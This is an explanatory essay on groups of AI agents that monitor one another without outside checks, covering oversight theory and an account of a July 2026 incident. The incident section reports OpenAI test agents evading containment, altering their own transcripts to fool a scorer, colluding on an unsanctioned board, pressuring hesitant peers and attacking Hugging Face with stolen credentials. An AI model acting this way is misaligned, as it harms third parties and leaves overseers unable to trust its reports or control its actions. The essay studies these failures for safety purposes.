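# AI collectives that monitor themselves: what goes wrong when no one outside checks their judgements

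## What a self-monitoring collective is

A self-monitoring collective is a group of AI agents that observe, judge and correct one another, and whose judgements no outside party can inspect or overrule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans towards a goal, adapt during a multi-step task, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. It may create files, do things on the web or hand work to other agents. Most current agents run on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text, including reasoning and commands to other software. The agents' principal is the person or organisation they should be working for.

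Some groups come close to this arrangement by design, because people struggle to follow agents that work at "superhuman speed and scale" (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Mutual policing can also arise unplanned. *The Troy Moment* (2026) cites work by Paglieri and colleagues on large swarms of research agents, in which exploits spread through shared infrastructure while other agents independently began whistleblowing and enforcing norms.

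### One cycle of mutual checking

Suppose a company gives ten agents the job of paying its suppliers. One agent handles each invoice, and another reviews the payment before the money is sent. The company has told them to pay an invoice only if it matches an order and a delivery, and only into the bank account on file. That instruction is the standard, the rule members use to judge one another's conduct.

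Agent 4 picks up an £8,200 invoice for office chairs. The order and the delivery note are both there, but the invoice has a new account number. Agent 4 updates the file and schedules the payment. Agent 7 then observes agent 4's work by reading the transcript, which is the record of agent 4's actions and written reasoning, and finds the changed number. It reaches a verdict, a judgement of whether the action is acceptable, and decides that the payment breaks the standard. It then makes a correction by putting the payment on hold, restoring the old number and sending the invoice back. The two agents may swap roles on the next invoice. Nobody at the company looks at the hold, or at the hundreds of payments that agent 7 let through.

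Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Over some months, the ten agents might come to accept a new account number whenever the covering e-mail looks genuine. This gradual movement away from the standard the company set is called drift. The transcript might leave out the step that mattered. Agent 7 might see the fault but have no power to hold the payment.

The verdict might also be wrong. Checking this requires the ground truth, which is the correct answer about the payment, established independently of what the members decided, for instance by telephoning the supplier. Approving a payment that breaks the standard is a missed violation, and rejecting one that was in order is a false alarm. Suppose 1,000 invoices come in during a month, 20 of them are fraudulent, and the reviewers reject 25, of which 12 are frauds. They have missed 8 violations and raised 13 false alarms. If all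 25 rejections had fallen on honest suppliers, the reviewers would have missed all 20 frauds, but the number of approvals and rejections would be the same, so without ground truth the company cannot tell a fairly good set of reviewers from a useless one.

Reviewers may also approve what they know to be wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for unwanted cooperation in competitive settings such as markets, where rival sellers' agents might keep prices high together. For agents that check one another, the word needs a wider meaning that covers cooperation against the interests or instructions of their principal. If agents 4 and 7 wave each other's payments through to save effort, they collude, even if they never exchange a message about it.

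### Degrees of outside check

An outside check is inspection or veto by a party that the collective neither chooses nor controls. Collectives can have more or less outside checking, but only one with none is self-monitoring in the strict sense.

| Outside check | What the principal can do | In the invoice office |
|---|---|---|
| None | See results only | The company watches its bank balance |
| Readable record | Reconstruct and understand what the agents did | A manager can open the transcript of the £8,200 payment |
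| Sampled audits, or spot checks | Compare a small random sample of actions or verdicts with ground truth | An accountant telephones the suppliers behind 30 of the 1,000 invoices |
| Veto | Refuse an action before it takes effect | Payments above £5,000 wait for a manager |
| Power to shut down | Halt the agents by means they cannot tamper with | The bank cuts off the agents' access on the company's order |

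The rows are not a strict progression. A company can have the power to shut its agents down but no readable record, so it will not know when to use that power. A record also does nothing until someone reads it, so an office that stores every transcript and opens none is, for practical purposes, in the top row. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who work with agents, found that participants rarely watched an agent while it ran and mostly reviewed the finished output. The researchers suspect this was because the developers assigned small tasks that were quick to run and easy to review, so the habit may not carry over to long tasks.

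An audit can also come too late to reverse a mistake. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists financial transactions among the irreversible actions for which review after the fact will not be enough if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is unacceptable. A misdirected payment for chairs is much less serious, but if auditors find it three weeks later, the money will probably not be recovered. They can still estimate how often the reviewers err, without examining every payment.

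A person with a veto may also fail to provide a real check. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says a check on a running agent needs a boundary on what the agent may do on its own authority, a checkpoint where risky actions wait, an independent basis for judgement, and a decision that can actually stop the action. A manager who approves large payments based on agent 7's summary has the checkpoint and the power to stop the payment but no independent basis for judgement, and so mostly just signs off on agent 7's verdict. Other overseers may understand the agent's actions fully but have no power to stop them. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), naming such a person as overseer "assigns accountability without control".

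### Arrangements that look similar

Many companies already use AI to watch AI without creating a self-monitoring collective. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes dedicated overseer agents that have no stake in the reward the other agents pursue and can slow those agents down or escalate a case to human review. In the invoice office, the overseer would be an eleventh agent that makes no payments and sends suspicious ones to the finance director, who is outside the group and can reject its verdict. If the director stops opening the messages and the eleventh agent's verdict becomes final, the office becomes a self-monitoring collective, with the overseer as one of its eleven members.

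A group headed by a human differs for a similar reason, since the human can overrule a verdict. But the human is an outside check only while they have the time and information to do so.

A group that merely cooperates is not a self-monitoring collective, because no member judges another's conduct. For example, ten agents may keep a shared list of paid invoices so that no supplier gets paid twice. They depend on one another and can fail together, typically through what Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together.

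*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) studies mathematically a design close to the self-monitoring collective. In its model, agents make decisions in sequence and serve as a safety net for one another, with no outsider involved. The process has peer *k*-oversight if, on every path of decisions that ends in harm, at least *k* different agents could each, at some point, have prevented the harm whatever the others did. Two-oversight therefore offers a defence against one rogue agent, and oversight by *k* + 1 agents offers a defence against *k* agents that collude. Peer oversight means that agents are able to prevent harm, but whether they would do so is a separate and much older question.

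### Who guards the guardians

In a satire on marriage, the Roman poet Juvenal describes a suspicious husband who sets guards over his wife, and asks who will guard the guards. About 500 years earlier, in Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon had said it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted the two views in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, and asked when rules do in fact hold.

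Juvenal's view leads to a regress. If the guards are corruptible, they need guards of their own, who need guards in turn, and the supply of guards is finite. Having each guard watch several people makes the supply last longer, but it can still run out.

Hurwicz answered that the regress is possible but not inevitable, and described several ways it can stop. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", will not act corruptly themselves and have the power or standing to discourage corruption in those below them. Well-run societies try to choose their judges from among these people. Where there are no intervenors, elections may stop the regress. The police and their supervisors may both be corrupt, but if the supervisors are elected, citizens can vote them out, and have a reason to because the police are supposed to protect them. Ambition can also be enough. Hurwicz described an agency whose staff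 took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended this with a sting operation. They were unelected and need not have been especially virtuous, since the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame.

The lecture also describes a small self-monitoring collective. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards are therefore enough to end the regress, but Hurwicz added that the circle works if watching someone also makes that person truthful. The ten invoice agents form such a circle, and their arrangement depends entirely on this condition. Closing the circle fixes the number of guards but gives guard 3 no reason to be honest about guard 2. If all three prefer an easy life, each can watch another guard and report nothing.

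Adding another layer of reviewers does not solve the problem by itself either. Suppose the company adds three senior agents to review the reviewers. The senior agents may also be careless, mistaken or colluding with the others, and the company is no better able to find out than it was before. Using language models as supervisors adds a further difficulty. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervising models can inherit the same biases as the agents they supervise, because they share the same underlying makeup, and that several supervisors who adopt one another's judgements can fail together. The result is correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges make together more often than chance would predict. The argument is conceptual, and the paper leaves experiments for later work. Extra layers are still useful, because a second reviewer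 with different blind spots will catch things the first one missed, but no one reviews the top layer, however many layers there are.

A principal who already knows some of the answers can end the regress. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) explains this with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the till with the bills every night, but is too busy to check his work. If she pays a bonus for each mismatch he reports, he will report mismatches without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. So now and then Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob cannot know which kind of night it is unless he compares the till with the bills.

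Nobody has to vouch for Ann's honesty, because the money is hers, and she knows the truth about the test nights because she set them up. The company could do much the same by slipping fake invoices in among the real ones. Rahman concedes a weakness in a version with a worker and a monitor. The principal occasionally tells the worker in secret to slack off, to see whether the monitor notices, and the worker can spoil the test by telling the monitor. Rahman's reply is that the two may just as well keep quiet, since neither gains by talking. That is somewhat reassuring when the two are strangers, but less so when they are agents that talk all day. In a self-monitoring collective, the problem arises before any test could leak, because nobody is in Ann's position.

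### Three questions inside "self-regulation"

Tomer Simon's *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) distinguishes three abilities, where people who hope that a group will regulate itself often have one in mind. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and earlier studied how crowds communicate in disasters, examined two incidents from 2026. In one of them, in July, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

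The group can be judged on three things, and success on one is no evidence of success on the others. The first is whether it coordinates well, for example whether the ten agents divide the invoices sensibly and avoid paying twice. The second is whether its beliefs are accurate, for example whether the account number they all rely on is really the supplier's. Simon uses "belief" to mean a statement that the agents made and acted on, with no claim about what goes on inside them. The third is whether the group's actions stay within what its principal authorised. Ten agents could share out the work perfectly, hold correct details for every supplier, and still spend the company's money on extra computing power that nobody approved.

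Agents can coordinate well and still be wrong, which is easy to overlook because agreement looks like confirmation. Cryptographic signatures let a reader check who wrote each message. Suppose agent 4 writes "bank details confirmed" without confirming anything, and the other nine copy the note and sign it. The file now holds ten authentically signed confirmations, but no one has telephoned the supplier. Simon draws here on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if a causal chain connects it to the fact that makes it true. All ten notes trace back to agent 4, which never checked the details. Signing, in Simon's words, "could not turn repetition into evidence". If one agent had made the call, it would have had evidence that the others could pass on.

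Simon's earlier research on human crowds covered the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, where people checked claims against what they could see. It also covered the kidnapping of three Israeli teenagers, when a military gag order was in force, rumours spread on WhatsApp and officials refuted none of them. From such cases, Simon infers that a group corrects its errors when it has something to check them against and a reason to check. For AI agents this is still a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured how often they challenge one another's false claims.

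Better fact-checking would not settle whether an action is authorised, because an agent can know every relevant fact and still do what its principal forbade. Whether agent 4 may accept a new account number depends on what the company allowed. If the company cannot overrule the agents' interpretation of its own instruction, their interpretation determines where the £8,200 goes.

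## The OpenAI agents that governed themselves in July 2026

For several days in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents decided among themselves what they were allowed to do, and nobody at OpenAI stepped in. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had coordinators, rules for sharing resources, a way to object to one another's plans and, by the end, signed orders. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. Their report is the main source on how the group ran itself.

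### How the group formed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. According to METR, each agent was told to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it got the flag any other way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending each to work alone. Of those that later joined the attack, about 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

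Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimated that 30–40% were, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of one another in a store of software packages they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on this improvised message board, and by the end of 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

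Agents got past the controls meant to contain them and altered parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them with the others. The attack escalated the next day. By OpenAI's count, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

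### What the investigators could see

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, which it estimates cover a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. The record is therefore fairly complete, but METR was limited in what it could ask and publish. OpenAI set the dates. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, six close to ones METR had published earlier and one added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the incident. OpenAI could remove anything not already public. It allowed thirty word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning, so METR had to paraphrase the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no fee, but it admits that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

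Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators were to look only at 7–13 July. METR gives 26 June as the official start, but nearly all its transcripts date from 7 July or later, so its account contains little about how the agents' habits began.

AI agents did much of the analysis, and METR warns that their analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The investigators also chose episodes to describe because they were interesting, so a striking decision on the board is good evidence that agents can make such decisions but poor evidence of how often they do.

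OpenAI had not asked the agents to judge one another or told them what to do if a peer misbehaved. The group worked like a self-monitoring collective while OpenAI neither read the transcripts nor stopped the runs, but it was not one in the strict sense, because OpenAI could have done either at any time. The incident is therefore not evidence of how well a system built for self-monitoring would do, with trained reviewers and a clear standard. It is a rare example of the rules agents make when they have to share work and no one has given them any.

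### Coordinators and assignments

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and left it to carry on the research. The new agent, called PHASEONE on the board, sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Its share of all assignments on the board fell from close to a fifth on 9 July to about a twentieth by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 agents METR drew at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE.

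Nobody had appointed PHASEONE, and it had no evident means of punishing a refusal. Simon calls the result an emergent hierarchy, meaning only that some agents gave directions and others accepted them. The record does not establish that any agent held a stable rank or could enforce a command. Most agents joined the attack for reasons other than a coordinator's instructions. METR analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that the reasons of 25 included a direct assignment or a division of labour, while the reasons of 97 included information about the scorer or access to it. The coordinators seem to have been steering agents that already wanted much the same thing.

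### HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP

The agents developed a small vocabulary to avoid interfering with one another's work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone temporarily, GO to lift the hold, VETO to reject a proposal, and STOP to call off an activity. They called the agent in charge of a shared file or job its owner. METR counted about 3,800 messages of this general kind, including plans and claims to a task, compared with about 37,000 used to share information or ideas and 19,000 used to make requests.

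Conventions spread mainly by imitation, and sometimes an idea caught on only at the second attempt. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, probably unaware of the first, had the same idea, and others took it up over the following hours.

Agents did not always comply with a HOLD. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that worked, in which JAN183411, an agent that directed much of the attack, asked the others to wait while it prepared to copy data. Elsewhere, an agent complained that others had "ignored our pause requests", and another found that someone had changed its team's shared files despite its HOLD. A third noted that many agents were violating a hold but decided to keep respecting it. METR describes no penalty for ignoring a HOLD, so compliance seems to have been voluntary.

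Impersonation was a further problem, because any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an unwanted response. About half an hour later CDA23, an important coordinator that day, published a cryptographic key and began to sign its messages. METR believes CDA23 wanted agents to be able to prove their identity when they gave a HOLD, GO or VETO. Within two and a half hours, at least 19 agents had posted keys. They signed 429 messages by the end of the day, including 90 from CDA23.

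Signing solved only part of the problem. Agents could use signatures to check that two HOLDs came from the same signer, but there was no independent proof of who that signer was, and no one had given any of the signers authority to issue a HOLD. Some agents did verify signatures, but at least one seems to have acted on a message because it carried a signature, without checking that the signature was valid.

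Simon compares the signatures with the altered transcripts. Some agents made identity easier to check when it helped them to know who was speaking. Others tampered with records they expected a scorer to read, because they believed a truthful record would lower their scores. He notes that the evidence does not show the same agents doing both. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that a group that builds good checks for its own use will also keep honest records for its principal.

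### Four decisions

#### The countdown

One team had built an altered version of a test program and stored a copy that the whole team relied on. Agent B owned the copy, and the team's rule was that only the owner could write to it. Then the copy disappeared, and B did not respond.

Agent D tested its spare copy, then hesitated, asking itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It remembered that agent C had once waited before making an emergency replacement, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, received no veto, and put the spare in place. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would hold off writing to the copy.

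D's conduct is hard to fault as procedure. D knew the rule, had a reason for breaking it, gave notice, followed a precedent and got the owner's approval afterwards. But the rule governed who could write to the file, and none of the reasoning METR quotes addresses whether the team should have altered a test program at all.

#### Forty seconds to object

Another agent posted a higher-stakes proposal and said that it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it. Nobody replied in the roughly 40 seconds it allowed, so it noted that there had been no veto and proceeded. METR could not tell what the task was.

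The rule, which D had also followed, was that a plan may go ahead if nobody objects after notice. Silence is weak evidence of agreement if objectors are unlikely to have seen the notice. Suppose five agents have a stake in a proposal and each looks at the board once every ten minutes, at unrelated times. In a given 40 seconds, each has a one in fifteen chance of looking, so the chance that none of them looks is (14/15)⁵, or about 71%. An agent that does look still has to read the proposal, think about it and write an answer, so silence would be the usual outcome even if all five were opposed.

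Deadlines could also pressure an agent that had doubts. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that this was a problem and paused. Another agent then wrote GO and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent's next recorded thought on the matter was "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and it carried on. Neither agent had the right to authorise an attack on Hugging Face.

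#### The email to a researcher

The most encouraging of the four decisions began when an agent realised that it could send email from a system the group had broken into. It considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked the others for consent or a veto. A second agent decided that the email would be unwanted contact and vetoed it, and the first agent dropped the idea.

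Here one agent raised an ethical concern, another vetoed the action on ethical grounds, and the veto held. OpenAI cites the exchange as a sign that some ethical boundaries remained active, but those boundaries were oddly placed. The first agent recorded the vetoing agent's name as 38148C. This was apparently the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials and later found the first way into the company's servers. METR says more cautiously that the vetoing agent probably took part in the attack. An agent that rejected a polite email to a researcher therefore seems to have been willing to use stolen credentials against the researcher's host. The email might also have made a person wonder who was writing.

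#### No HOLD, so go ahead

A single agent quickly made the last decision. After obtaining credentials for a cloud computing service, it checked the board for objections. In METR's paraphrase, it reasoned that there were no HOLDs and that nothing on the board prohibited using the credentials outside Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, the agent concluded that it was free to find out what they gave access to.

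A HOLD meant that someone was using a shared resource, or was about to, and that other agents should wait. The absence of a HOLD meant at most that nobody else was using the resource or about to, but the agent took it as permission to use something that belonged to neither the group nor OpenAI. This could happen without any agent approving the use or being dishonest or careless. The agent checked whether its peers had forbidden the action, but the limit that mattered was in its task instructions.

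### How rarely objections mattered

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. This figure describes what happened to dissent once this group had formed, not the share of AI agents in general that would join such an attack. These agents had already stayed on a channel that OpenAI never approved, many of them because they had given up on doing their task honestly, and nearly all ran on the same model.

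The agents often noted in their reasoning that their actions were outside their task, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another did not reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines because it thought this was too risky, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

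A few agents did refuse. METR quotes one that recognised malicious activity and decided to avoid it. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away", including one that called the board's conduct "clearly unethical". It also says that some agents took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. These refusals matter because they came from agents in much the same position as those that joined, but they had little effect on the rest. When an agent that objects leaves a group, the remaining members are slightly more unanimous.

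METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It found between 3 and 6, at most about one in 200, and none of them did so. Some thought that reporting was not their job. Others reasonably saw no one to tell, since they were in an automated test with no user. OpenAI had provided no obvious way to raise an alarm, but METR adds that the agents did not look for one.

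Some agents took their concerns to the message board instead and treated it as a reasonable authority. One saw a private key in a log and posted a call for urgent containment. The problem was real, but the agent was reporting it to the group that had probably caused the leak. A conscientious agent might well think that it had done its duty by making such a report.

### The false belief about scoring

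Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any of their tasks. As METR understands the scoring, submitting that flag would have earned full marks. Instead, the agents spent days trying to make their answers look legitimate, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw.

They had good reason to think so. According to the published paper on ExploitGym, a solution needs both the right flag and the right method, and the agents' instructions had warned them about other methods. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check the method. In OpenAI's words, the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

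The agents thought that the scorer would look for the first place where the flag appeared in a transcript, so they called an agent that had seen its calculated flag too early "poisoned" and warned newcomers not to look. PHASEONE had recruiters who sought volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task, and some recruiters told poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose. One agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others. The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though METR could not confirm that it did.

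If METR is right about the scoring, a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting its flag. In that case, a mistake they all shared led some members to urge others to give up a passing mark for the good of the group. Their sincerity probably made them more persuasive.

The group corrected other mistakes. The virtual computers on which the agents worked sometimes reset without warning, and the agents wanted to know why. An early theory was that the machines were running out of memory. It lost support after some agents reported that their machines had reset with plenty of memory free. When another agent predicted the time of the next wave of resets and none came, others quickly rejected its forecast. Even so, a later agent used another bad forecast to persuade some of its peers to hurry their plans.

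Any agent could notice when a prediction about resets failed. The agents could not test their belief about scoring in the same way, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, and it could not come back to tell the others its mark. Some agents sent back traces of the scoring process after they had finished, and one revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but the group could not tell from this whether anyone would read the transcripts. OpenAI knew how it scored the test, but the agents had no legitimate way to ask. The comparison fits Simon's hypothesis that groups correct errors when they have something to check them against, although two examples from one incident cannot establish it.

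### What OpenAI saw, and the earlier wiki

OpenAI's explanation begins with the research model's training for persistence and for working with other agents. In at least one training run, agents had found unauthorised ways to share information, and the more serious cases became more frequent as the run went on. OpenAI also says agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents gave them. It is now building exercises to teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

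After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to treat the July agents as typical. However, the test measured only a model's tendency to attack, so it does not show whether a group of better-instructed agents would restrain a member that attacked anyway.

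OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that staff traced a security tool's 27 June alert to agents using an improvised board, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down the software store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board, and resumed testing. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had a new board.

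OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour while investigating the incident. Unusual activity on its own systems alerted OpenAI on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

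METR is the better source on what the agents were thinking. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning. That is a fair criticism of the technical report, though the shorter statement OpenAI published the same day quotes a good deal of it. OpenAI cites the refusals and the email veto as evidence that some boundaries held, while METR stresses how rarely ethical concerns limited what agents did. Both can be true, but METR's point is more useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on such boundaries.

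OpenAI's agents had gathered in this way before July. Simon also describes an incident that began in May on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only about twenty times in the previous ten years. The agents were doing research tasks and were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to edit the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, although one agent could use several. The published accounts do not describe coordinators like those in July, but a human moderator could remove what the agents wrote. When the moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names that began "ZZZ".

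## The standard: why mutual enforcement can hold any rule in place

The July agents had rules but little means of enforcing them. When members can penalise one another, their rules become much harder to break. This helps the principal if the members enforce the standard it set, but penalties can keep a harmful rule in place just as well as a useful one.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

The threat of punishment keeps people following a rule only if someone is willing to carry it out. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe, punishing a rule-breaker takes time and effort, while the whole group benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Members who obey the rule but leave the punishing to others therefore do better than those who punish, so punishment never becomes more than moderately common.

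Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, found a way round this. If nearly all members punish anyone who breaks the rule, and also anyone who fails to punish when they should, this behaviour can be evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare member who acts differently does worse than the rest, so its way of acting does not spread. The "anything else" in the title is troubling because almost any behaviour that is costly to the individual can become stable in this way, whether or not it benefits the group.

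A simplified example shows why. A group has 20 members, and obeying a rule costs each of them 1 unit per round. If a member breaks the rule, each of the 19 others imposes a penalty of 0.2, for a total of 3.8. Breaking the rule saves 1 and costs 3.8, so members obey. In general, with *n* members, a penalty *p* from each of the others and a cost *c* of obeying, it pays to obey whenever

(*n* − 1) × *p* > *c*.

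This condition does not depend on whether the rule does any good. If the rule is useful, and each member's obedience gives every other member 0.1, then a member gains 1.9 from the obedience of the 19 others whether or not it obeys, so the gain cannot affect its choice. A harmful rule might make every agent send the others a long report on each invoice. If each agent loses 0.1 by reading another agent's reports, a member loses 1.9 to the others' reports whether or not it sends its own.

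| Result for one member, per round | Useful rule | Harmful rule |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys, like everyone else | +0.9 | −2.9 |
| Is the only one to break the rule | −1.9 | −5.7 |
| Loss from breaking the rule alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Everyone drops the rule and its penalties | 0 | 0 |

All 20 members would be better off if they dropped the harmful rule together, but any member that drops it alone loses 2.8.

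The same reasoning explains why members punish. Say a member loses 0.05 by penalising a rule-breaker. If it refuses, the 18 members other than itself and the rule-breaker each penalise it by 0.2, so it loses 3.6 instead. Members must also punish anyone who fails to punish a non-punisher, and so on, so the group needs no separate layer of guards. This is one way to give each guard a reason to do its job, which Hurwicz's circle of three guards lacked. Once everyone obeys, no member has to take the 0.05 loss, because there is nobody to punish.

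In the example, at least six others must be willing to punish violations for the rule to hold, because five can impose a penalty of only 1, which just cancels the saving from breaking it. A rule that all 19 others enforce can therefore survive the loss of 13 enforcers. A better rule with only five supporters cannot get started through punishment. The group may therefore keep a bad rule for a long time simply because it was there first.

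All this assumes that members can see violations, that penalties reach the right member and that the member cares about them. In experiments with people, some penalties fall on members who cooperated. For AI agents, a penalty might be a blocked task or a poor review. Even if the agents felt nothing about it, the penalty would matter if they had learned to avoid such outcomes, or if the company kept the agents with the best reviews and replaced the others.

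### The case for self-government

Boyd and Richerson's result does not show which rule a group will adopt, and people often adopt sensible ones. In *Reformulating the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures, which many people can use at once. It is hard to keep others out, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to the rest. Ostrom found many cases in which users did not ruin the resource even though no government or private owner had taken charge, contrary to a familiar argument that they would.

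She drew eight design principles from long-lasting arrangements of this kind. It is clear where the resource ends and who may use it. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more. Most of the people affected can take part in changing the rules. Those who monitor the users are users themselves or answer to them. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. There are cheap, quick ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise. Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work.

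The principles about monitoring and penalties could almost describe a self-monitoring collective. A 1991 version of *Covenants With and Without a Sword* cites fishers, irrigators and herders who had repeatedly organised themselves, watched one another and punished those who broke their commitments. But such groups are rarely entirely free of outside control. A herder who thinks the others have cheated or attacked him can usually go to the police or a court, and the last two principles assume authorities above the group.

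*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports laboratory experiments on the question. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's view that agreements are mere words without a sword to enforce them. Participants repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource whose returns fell if the group invested too much. Some groups could talk, some could pay to fine other members, and some could do both.

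Groups that could fine one another but not talk used fines too heavily, and the cost of imposing and paying them consumed much of what better behaviour had gained. Groups that could discuss a joint plan and choose their own system of fines did far better, and came close to the highest return available. They had no outside enforcer, though the experimenters guaranteed that everyone received accurate information about what the group had invested and that every fine was paid.

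These results are a serious objection to the idea that only an outsider can make a group keep its word. They also suggest that members should help write the rules they enforce. However, a group of AI agents is not self-governing in the same sense as the fishers, who govern their own fishery. The invoice agents are looking after someone else's money.

### Cartels govern themselves too

A price-fixing cartel is a group of rival companies that agree to keep prices high. Each member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, so the cartel has much the same problem as a group of fishers tempted to overfish. The agreement is illegal, so the cartel cannot ask a court to enforce it and has to watch its members and punish those who cheat itself.

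In the early 1990s, the main producers of lysine, an amino acid added to animal feed, divided the world market among themselves. They reported their monthly sales to one of the members, the Japanese company Ajinomoto. A producer that sold more than its quota was supposed to make up for it by buying from one that had sold less. The harsher threat was that the American producer Archer Daniels Midland would use its spare capacity to flood the market. By the standards of Ostrom's principles, the arrangement was quite well designed, with clear membership, agreed shares, monitoring by the members, and a mild penalty backed by a harsher one.

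Because this design worked well, the cartel's customers paid more for lysine. The members counted selling more lysine at a lower price as cheating, though customers wanted exactly that. The members' monitoring would never have exposed the scheme to customers. The scheme came to light because an executive at Archer Daniels Midland became an FBI informant and recorded the meetings.

Members who bear the consequences of a rule tend to choose rules that are good for themselves, which benefit outsiders only if the two groups' interests happen to coincide. The most natural reply to Boyd and Richerson, that such members will choose a better rule, is therefore only partly right. Ostrom thought users of a resource were more likely to organise if they depended on it for much of their living and could easily get reliable signs of its condition. A fishing village with a foolish rule will see its catch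 fall, and its members will have good reason to change the rule. The lysine cartel also bore the consequences of its rule, but those were higher profits, so its members had good reason to keep it.

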